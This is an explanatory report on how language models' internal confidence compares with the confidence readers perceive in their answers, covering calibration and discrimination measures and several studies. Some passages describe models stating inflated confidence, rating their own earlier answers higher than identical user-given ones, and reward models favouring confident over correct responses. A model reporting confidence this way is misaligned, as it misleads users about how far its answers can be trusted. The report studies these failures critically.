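# The gap between a language model's internal confidence and the confidence its users perceive

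## What the gap is and how it is measured

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by computing probabilities for what could come next in a text. These probabilities also show how likely the model rates the answer it gives. Users normally see only the written answer and must judge from the prose whether to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. A model answers a multiple-choice question with option C, to which it assigns a probability of 0.46, and writes an explanation for its choice. The correct answer is A, but a reader of the question and the explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95.

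The 0.46 is the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, read from the probabilities of its tokens (the words and word pieces that make up its text). The 0.95 is perceived confidence, a reader's estimate, based on the text shown, of how likely the answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues call these "model confidence" and "human confidence". The term "model confidence" does not imply that the model feels sure. C had the highest probability of the four options, but the other three together had 0.54, so by the model's own probabilities C was more likely wrong than right. The text gave the reader no sign of this. Mark Steyvers, the study's lead author, told UC Irvine (2025), his university, that "there's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

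### Sounding sure and being right

Perceived confidence could mean how sure the model seems or how likely the reader thinks its answer is to be right. A reader can think the model seems very sure and still disbelieve its answer.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which piece to place in a puzzle and the model replied that it had placed one. For each reply, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident the model sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the piece the person meant. Participants who saw only the model's original message gave average ratings of 85.5 for confidence and 77.6 for likelihood of being right. Another group, who read the same messages but could also see the puzzle board, thought the model sounded about as confident (83.3) but rated its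 likelihood of being right at only 53.7. The model had chosen correctly on about 36% of these turns.

Some studies measure only how confident an answer seems to users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more confident than hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and hallucinations as more confident than refusals to answer. A participant who rates a false answer as confident has not made a mistake, since the answer may well have sounded confident.

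Most experiments on the gap ask people how likely an answer is to be correct, rather than how confident the model seems, and this report uses "perceived confidence" to mean that estimate from here on. Steyvers and colleagues at one point describe the gap as lying between the model's confidence and people's perception of that confidence, but they asked participants for the probability that the answer was correct. Such an estimate can draw on more than the text. For example, a physicist who reads a fluent but wrong explanation of a collision will give it a lower probability of being correct, however confident it sounds.

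The design of their experiments kept this influence small. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test of high-school to professional subjects on which people without specialist training score near chance. For the trivia questions, participants were told not to look up the answers. The multiple-choice participants also had to pick their own answer after seeing the model's, which gives a rough check on what they knew. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so their estimates must have rested mostly on what the model had written.

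### Calibration

It takes many answers to tell whether 0.46 or 0.95 was the better estimate, because answers with a probability of 0.46 should be right nearly half the time and an answer rated 0.95 will occasionally be wrong. The usual test measures calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% will be right.

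The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sorts the answers into them by their confidence ratings. Each bin then has an average confidence and an accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that were right. The ECE is the average distance between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

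$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and *B<sub>m</sub>* the set of answers in bin *m*. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. The formula works for ratings from any source, so researchers can use it to score both a model's probabilities and a reader's estimates on the same answers.

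Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to five of them, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. A reader finds all ten explanations convincing and gives each answer a 0.85 probability of being right. Six of the ten are right, so the reader's ECE is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

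The calibration gap is the reader's calibration error minus the model's, here 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. It compares how well the reader's and the model's confidence match the model's accuracy, so it differs from the distance between 0.46 and 0.95 in the opening example. If a model's probabilities are too low, a reader who trusts the model more than those probabilities warrant may be better calibrated than the model, and the gap is then negative.

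### What a calibration diagram adds

A calibration diagram, also called a reliability diagram, shows each bin separately. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes plotting each bin's average confidence against the share of its answers that were right. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) puts confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, so points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. In the example, the model has two points on the diagonal, at 0.4 and 0.8, and the reader has one point well below it, at a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.6.

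The ECE measures the size of each such offset but not its direction. A second reader who rated all ten answers at 0.35 would also have an ECE of 0.25, although this reader trusts the answers too little and the first reader trusts them too much. To separate the two cases, Steyvers and colleagues also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each excess by the bin's average confidence. The first reader's overconfidence error is 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21, and the second reader's is 0. On the trivia questions in their study, the internal confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.141 but an overconfidence error of only 0.008, because its probabilities were mostly too low.

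The calibration gap is a difference between two ECEs, so it also ignores the direction of the errors. An underconfident model and an overconfident reader can have equal ECEs, and therefore a gap of zero, even when their confidence ratings are far apart. Only the reliability diagrams or the overconfidence error will show this difference.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on a tool for inspecting such diagrams, warns that overconfident and underconfident ratings can cancel inside one bin. Suppose four answers are rated 0.55 and all are right, while four others are rated 0.95 and two are right. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, which gives an ECE of 0. Bins a tenth wide separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.45. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE can underestimate the true error, but argue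 that this should matter little because they compare ECEs with one another. That is reasonable as long as the bins understate the error to a similar degree for the model and the reader.

### Discrimination

If the trusting reader learns that the model is right only 60% of the time and lowers every rating from 0.85 to 0.6, average confidence equals accuracy, and both the ECE and the calibration gap fall to 0. But the reader has learned nothing about any particular answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) likewise notes that a model that is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

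That power is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is the AUC, short for area under the curve (some papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compute it, one compares every correct answer with every wrong answer and counts how often the correct one has the higher rating:

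$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_c N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

*N<sub>c</sub>* and *N<sub>w</sub>* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>* are their ratings, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second term counts a tie as half, which is a common convention, but the formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues has only the first term. Without the second term, someone who rated every answer the same would score 0 instead of 0.5, the score for guessing.

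The example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability is higher for the correct answer in 12 pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the model's AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The reader gives every answer the same rating, so all 24 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, whether that rating is 0.85 or 0.6.

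The last row of the table adds a second reader, who overrates everything but can tell the stronger five answers from the weaker five.

| Who rates | Rating of the five answers with four right | Rating of the five answers with two right | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| First reader | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First reader, after lowering every rating | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
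| Second reader | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The two readers start with the same ECE. The second reader's ratings already rank the answers as well as the model's internal confidence does, so this reader only needs to become more sceptical overall. General scepticism would fix the first reader's ECE but would not improve the ranking. The discrimination gap, defined as the AUC of internal confidence minus the AUC of perceived confidence, measures this difference. It is 0.21 for the first reader, both before and after the added scepticism, and 0 for the second.

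Psychologists drew this distinction before researchers applied it to language models. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate a person's sensitivity (how well their confidence distinguishes their correct judgements from their incorrect ones) from bias (their overall tendency to report high or low confidence). Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy reflect both. The AUC measures sensitivity separately from bias because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which a general shift up or down doesn't change. Fleming and Lau also caution that the AUC changes with the difficulty of the task, so values from different sets of questions are hard to compare. The discrimination gap partly avoids this problem because it scores the model and the reader on the same answers.

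The effect of the uniform 0.6 also appears in real data. Poelitz and colleagues examined 554 puzzle moves by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Its token probabilities averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the moves were correct, and the ECE was 0.442. The researchers then rescaled the probabilities with a single constant, which they fitted using the correct answers. This lowered the average to 0.53 and the ECE to 0.157, while the AUC went from 0.644 to 0.623. The average probability was now much closer to the model's overall accuracy, but the probabilities were no more useful for telling correct moves from mistakes.

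A model's ability to tell its errors from its knowledge therefore limits what better communication could convey to a reader. Yona and colleagues also use the term "discrimination gap", but they mean a shortfall in this ability, with no reader involved. In their simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

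### Which answers to check

Even so, an AUC of 0.71 is useful to someone with limited time. Suppose the reader of the ten answers can look up only five. Using the model's probabilities, the reader would check the five rated 0.4 and find three of the four errors. If every answer were rated 0.85, or every answer 0.6, the reader would have to choose arbitrarily and would find two errors on average. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, participants who saw only the model's original messages were in a similar position, and they accepted 79% of the correct moves and 78% of the wrong ones.

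## How a model's internal confidence is read

Steyvers and colleagues read internal confidence in two ways, one for multiple-choice questions and one for short answers. For multiple choice, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 a question with four options and looked at the probabilities for the next token. The interfaces to these models returned the five likeliest tokens, each with a log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the token's probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean smaller probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues kept the values for the letters A to D, turned them back into probabilities and normalised them, which means dividing each by the sum of the four:

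$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the log-probability of letter *i*. Suppose the four letters have log-probabilities of −0.9, −1.6, −2.3 and −2.3. Their probabilities are about 0.41, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.81. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.12, so the model's answer is A and its internal confidence is 0.50.

The remaining 0.19 of the probability was on other tokens, such as "Sure" at the start of a chatty reply. Normalising discards it, so the 0.50 describes only how the model's probability divides among the four letters. The top letter's normalised probability also can't fall below 0.25, however little the model has learned about the subject.

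### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Trivia questions come without answer options, and a model can word the same answer in several ways. The probability of "JFK" alone would understate a model's confidence in an answer it might also write as "John F. Kennedy". Steyvers and colleagues therefore used a version of P(True), a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is true or false. The internal confidence is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a log-probability of −1.9 and "false" one of −0.4, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.67, and P(True) is 0.15/0.82, or about 0.18.

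A model can give an answer and then rate it as probably false. P(True) judges each answer separately, so the values for competing answers need not add up to 1, and in practice they don't. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the confidence of six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in each of the four options of MMLU questions separately, using P(True), a stated percentage and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should total 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on who appeared to have given the answer.

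The experiment mainly compared the model's confidence in an option when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation with its confidence when the same option appeared in the user's message. P(True) was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Stated percentages were 18 points higher, and ratings on the verbal scale, converted to numbers from 0 to 1, were 0.268 higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.076 in P(True), 11.2 points in stated percentages and 0.222 on the verbal scale.

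Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They placed every option in the model's turn, including options the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from how the conversation presents the answer, not from how the model produced it. They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which lowered the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average. This helps when confidence is too high. P(True) was mostly too low on the trivia questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, so a framing that lowered it further would have made calibration worse.

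### Repeated samples and stated percentages

Two other measures need only the model's text. One is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the same answer recurs. The other is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested both stated confidence and agreement between samples on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further samples had much lower AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Some of the shortfall arises because three samples allow only four possible scores. But four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight matched all three samples, and further sampling may not expose such errors, because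 a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it every time.

These AUCs are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. They also depend on a correct answer key, since a mistake in the key can make a correct, high-confidence answer look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919. For instance, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

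The wording of the request also affects a model's stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts, one for the probability that the answer was right and the other for the probability that it was wrong. Ratings changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An application that showed only answers above 0.8 would have shown or hidden those answers depending on the prompt. The comparison rating in this test is called P(True), but the model wrote it as a number, so the result applies to stated confidence and not to the token-based method.

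Stated confidence can also be almost useless as a guide to correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as guessing, yet reported average confidence between 73% and 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. Lee, an independent researcher, had picked texts that defy expectations, since the youngest writer's answer was the most formal. Three texts on one task are too few to estimate how often models fail like this, but the results show that stated confidence that tracks correctness on trivia need not do so on questions that invite a wrong guess.

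Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected stated confidence ratings and token probabilities from four models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two measures. The stated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one of the models, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also examined activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They could use the activations just before the answer to predict 58% of the variance in token-based confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence, and the two predictions overlapped little. Token probabilities therefore capture only part of the information about confidence inside the model, so they are a reasonable reference but not the only possible one.

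### What training does to calibration

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and write responses people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two stages on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to the option letters. They computed the ECE over all four options, whereas most studies use only the probability of the chosen option.

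| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, after further training | ECE, base | ECE, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

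Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158 on average, of which 0.131 came from the training itself and the rest from putting the question in chat format.

The comparison measures only the combined effect of the further training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from training on people's preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two earlier explanations that point to this stage. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used to score responses during training often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argued that optimising for preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right.

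A model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated mainly because they are too extreme. Before using GPT-4o's probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. A constant of 4.1 gave the best calibration. With two options, this would turn a confidence of 0.99 into 0.75. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUC 0.90, so the original probabilities had been far too extreme but still ranked the answers well. To find the constant, the researchers needed 1,000 questions of the same kind with known answers, which nobody has for the mixed questions of an ordinary chat.

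The direction of the error also varies with the readout and the questions. In this experiment, the options were numbered instead of lettered, and GPT-4o's probabilities for the ones it chose were too high, whereas P(True) was mostly too low on the trivia questions. The models also differed, because Steyvers and colleagues call theirs GPT-4o but accessed it as gpt-4o-mini.

### Whether models act on their internal confidence

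Token probabilities are a doubtful reference point unless they are connected to what a model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this connection by giving models the option not to answer. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without that option and recorded its confidence, then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth choice. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on, with an effect about ten times as large as question difficulty or the other factors they tested. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

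The link was loose, though. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. With an AUC of 0.90 and no ties, if GPT-4o had withheld exactly the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, at least 81% of the rest would have been correct.

To test for causation, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest change towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest change towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

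Given these numbers, the researchers almost certainly altered something that controls abstention, but it is less clear that they altered confidence. They had chosen the 50 questions by the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. A difference computed from questions chosen this way may partly encode a tendency to abstain, and changing that tendency would change abstention even if the model's confidence in its answers stayed the same. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but the measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which also helps determine whether the model abstains. The prediction from confidence recorded before the abstention option was added avoids this problem, but it is only a correlation.

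In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but GPT-4o still abstained about half the time when its internal confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. Internal confidence seems to influence what these models do, but telling them to act on it doesn't guarantee that they will.

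### Long answers and extended reasoning

All of this evidence concerns questions with short answers. A paragraph has no comparable single probability. Multiplying the probabilities of 100 tokens at 0.95 each gives 0.006, a number that mostly reflects how many other ways there were to write the paragraph. P(True) is also hard to apply to the whole text, because a paragraph can contain both true and false statements.

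An alternative is to have the model rate each claim separately. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. The articles supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate. Even accurate ratings for single claims could mislead a reader about the whole set, because five independent claims that each have a 0.92 chance of being true are all true only about two-thirds of the time.

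Internal confidence is also harder to read when a model writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before it answers, as many current models do. The trace has often already named the answer before the model gives the final letter. The letter's probability may then be close to 1 simply because the model is repeating its conclusion, even if another run would have reached a different one. Sampling several complete runs would capture that variation, but it would take more compute and still miss falsehoods that the model repeats across runs. Kumaran and colleagues limited three of their four models to three tokens of output, and Steyvers and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters directly after the question, so their results apply to answers without a trace.

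### Access to token probabilities

Outsiders can't read the token probabilities of many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers can get log-probabilities from them, but only with reasoning turned off.

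Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that log-probabilities were available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them. A reply said that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and applied to all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted an error message to the same effect. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, but these are consistent with each other.

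Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. The page does not cover Anthropic's native interface.

When a model doesn't expose its token probabilities, developers who want to show users a confidence rating have to rely on percentages in the model's output or on repeated samples of its answers, though both methods have weaknesses. Researchers who want token probabilities have to use open-weight models, older commercial models, or models with reasoning switched off.

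### When internal confidence is wrong

Accurately conveying a model's confidence tells readers how likely an answer is to be right only if the model is well calibrated. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's probabilities were inflated. A reader who knew them exactly would have had a calibration gap of zero but would still have expected almost every move to be right, when only about half were.

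If a model's probabilities are too extreme but rank its answers well, as GPT-4o's did before temperature scaling, developers can rescale them using questions with known answers and convey the rescaled probabilities to users. These estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, so they are more useful than the original probabilities for deciding whether to rely on it. The estimates hold only for questions like those used for the rescaling.

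Poor ranking is harder to repair. Gemma 3 27B's token-based confidence had an AUC of only 0.62 on the questions used by Kumaran and colleagues. As in the puzzle study, rescaling such probabilities would do little to show the reader which answers to doubt. When a model repeats a falsehood in every sample, as happened in the trivia study about where the ambulance originated, the reader needs an outside source to find the error.

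## How far readers overestimate answers with default explanations

In their *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for the multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For the trivia questions, from the public TriviaQA collection, they used GPT-4o mini, which they label GPT-4o.

The researchers first recorded the internal confidence of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, and of GPT-4o mini on 5,000 trivia questions. From these they drew 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, 35 in each of ten subjects, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. They spread the selection about evenly over the range of internal confidence, so readers would see plenty of answers in which the model had little confidence.

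Another prompt gave the model its own answer and requested an explanation that included that answer. The prompt contained no instruction about how certain to sound, so the result was a default explanation. For an MMLU question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 named velocity, described what happens in an inelastic collision, and ended with "Therefore, the correct answer is [A] Velocity."

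Experiment 1 tested these default explanations on 122 people, of whom 41 saw explanations from GPT-3.5, 39 from PaLM2 and 42 from GPT-4o mini. Experiment 2, which varied the wording and length of the explanations, had another 179 participants. The researchers recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each person saw 40 questions with one model's explanations and, without seeing the model's own probabilities, estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

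### Readers against models

| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, readers | Calibration gap | AUC, model | AUC, readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

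On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was about two to two and a half times the model's. On trivia, the two were almost equal, mainly because the readers' error was lower there, since GPT-4o mini's error was similar to that of the other models. The two were close even though GPT-4o mini's probabilities were mostly too low and at least half of the readers' error came from ratings that were too high.

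The discrimination gap was large in all three cases. The readers' AUCs were all about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the models' were about 0.75 or higher. Readers of the trivia explanations were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The average overestimate

The ECE alone doesn't show by how many percentage points readers overestimated the answers' accuracy, but Steyvers and colleagues also report the overconfidence error, and the two measures together put limits on that number.

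The overconfidence error multiplies each bin's excess of confidence over accuracy by the bin's average confidence. That average is at most 1, so the score can't be larger than the total excess. For readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, the overconfidence error was 0.220 and the ECE was 0.264. Overestimates therefore made up at least 0.220 of the ECE, and underestimates at most 0.044. The average rating minus the accuracy equals the overestimates minus the underestimates, so it was at least 0.220 − 0.044 = 0.176. It could not exceed 0.264, the value if there were no underestimates at all. In general, with OE for the overconfidence error:

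$$2\,\mathrm{OE}-\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;\overline{\mathrm{conf}}-\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}$$

Readers' overconfidence error was 0.229 for PaLM2 and 0.084 for GPT-4o mini. Adding the limits to each model's accuracy on the selected questions gives a rough range for the average rating.

| Model and questions | Accuracy on the selected questions | Average overestimate | Average rating by readers |
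|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 18 to 26 points | 73% to 81% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 17 to 29 points | 67% to 79% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0 to 17 points | 63% to 80% |

Any average between 73% and 79% would fit all three rows, so readers may have given about the same average rating regardless of which model wrote the explanation or how often that model was right. If so, calibration was better on trivia largely because GPT-4o mini was right more often, not because its explanations were more informative.

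### Harder questions than usual

The accuracy figures in that table depend on how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions in the pool, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. The researchers had chosen questions that spread the model's internal confidence evenly, so low-confidence answers made up a much larger share of the experiment than of the pool. The same procedure lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55% and PaLM2's from 51% to 50%.

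Selecting questions this way can raise readers' measured calibration error without affecting the model's. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 20% with a confidence of 0.5. It is right 82% of the time. A reader who knows this overall accuracy but can't tell the two kinds of answer apart rates every answer at 0.82 and has an ECE of 0.

If a researcher picks equal numbers of answers at 0.9 and 0.5 confidence, accuracy falls to 70%. The model's ECE is still 0, because 90% of its answers at 0.9 and half of those at 0.5 are still right. The reader doesn't know about the selection and still rates every answer at 0.82, so the reader's ECE is now 0.12.

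If readers had given the same average ratings on the full pools, they would still have overestimated GPT-3.5 by 10 to 18 points and PaLM2 by 16 to 28, but they would have underestimated GPT-4o mini on trivia by 5 to 22 points. These figures are approximate because ratings would probably have risen on easier questions, though only a little, since readers rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones.

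The choice of questions could therefore explain all of the overestimate on trivia, but not all of the overestimate on multiple choice. UC Irvine announced the study as showing that people "generally overestimate the accuracy" of language models' outputs, a broader claim than the trivia results support.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models rating their own answers stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and they were more overconfident on harder questions. Psychologists had already found this "hard-easy" effect in people's confidence in their own judgements. It arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Readers whose ratings barely change with difficulty should show the same effect, so the size of their overestimate should depend on the mix of easy and hard questions.

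It still made sense to include so many doubtful answers, because with only a few, the experiment could hardly have shown whether readers notice them. People may also consult a model mostly about things they find hard, and some of those questions will be hard for the model too. Readers do overestimate the answers to such questions, even if the effect disappears in an average over easy trivia.

This objection applies much less to the discrimination gap. In the invented example, the reader's AUC is 0.5 before and after the selection, and the model's rises only from 0.72 to 0.74. In the real data, the models' AUCs on the full pools were 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini. The selection therefore lowered the AUCs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which, if anything, made the gap look smaller for those two models.

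### Pooled ratings and ties

Each person gave only 40 ratings, too few to sort into bins, so Steyvers and colleagues pooled about 1,600 ratings from everyone who read the same model's explanations and computed one ECE from them. Pooling can hide individual errors. Suppose one person rates 20 answers at 0.8 and all 20 are right, while another rates 20 answers at 0.8 and only 12 are right. Together they have an accuracy of 32 out of 40, or 0.8, and an ECE of 0, although each is off by 0.2. A typical reader may therefore be less well calibrated than the pooled score suggests. A single pooled value also doesn't show how much readers differ, so a calibration gap as small as the 0.024 on trivia may be noise.

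The researchers calculated an AUC for each participant and averaged the results. The printed formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer have the same rating. People who rate 40 answers are likely to reuse round numbers such as 80 or 90, while a model's token probabilities rarely coincide. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the readers' AUCs are too low and the discrimination gaps too large. The data and code are public, so others can check this.

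### What readers knew about the subjects

People without specialist training score near chance on MMLU, so most participants had little knowledge to check an explanation against. At the end of the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues asked them to estimate how well they would do without help in each of the ten subjects. The median estimate ranged from 30% in subjects such as high-school physics to 45% in subjects such as high-school world history.

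The researchers then compared people who rated themselves above 50% in a subject with those who rated themselves below 50%. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for the first group and 0.579 for the second, and the ECE was 0.289 for the first and 0.292 for the second. Neither difference was reliable, and the results for PaLM2 were similar.

Feeling knowledgeable about a subject did not help participants judge the model's answers in it. This comparison can't show how well experts would do, because expecting to get 60% on a high-school history quiz doesn't make someone a historian, and people's estimates of their own knowledge may be wrong. A doctor reading a model's medical explanation could do much better than either group.

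Two other experiments suggest that readers' knowledge matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the model's solution, with no explanation, trusted wrong answers most often. The researchers attributed this to limited knowledge of the subject.

Participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) answered questions with the help of an AI assistant called Theta. They were right 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, yet they tended to be less confident in their answers when Theta was right. One explanation the researchers offer is that participants had wrong intuitions about these questions, which would have made Theta's correct answers seem doubtful.

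### Confidence after seeing a model's answer

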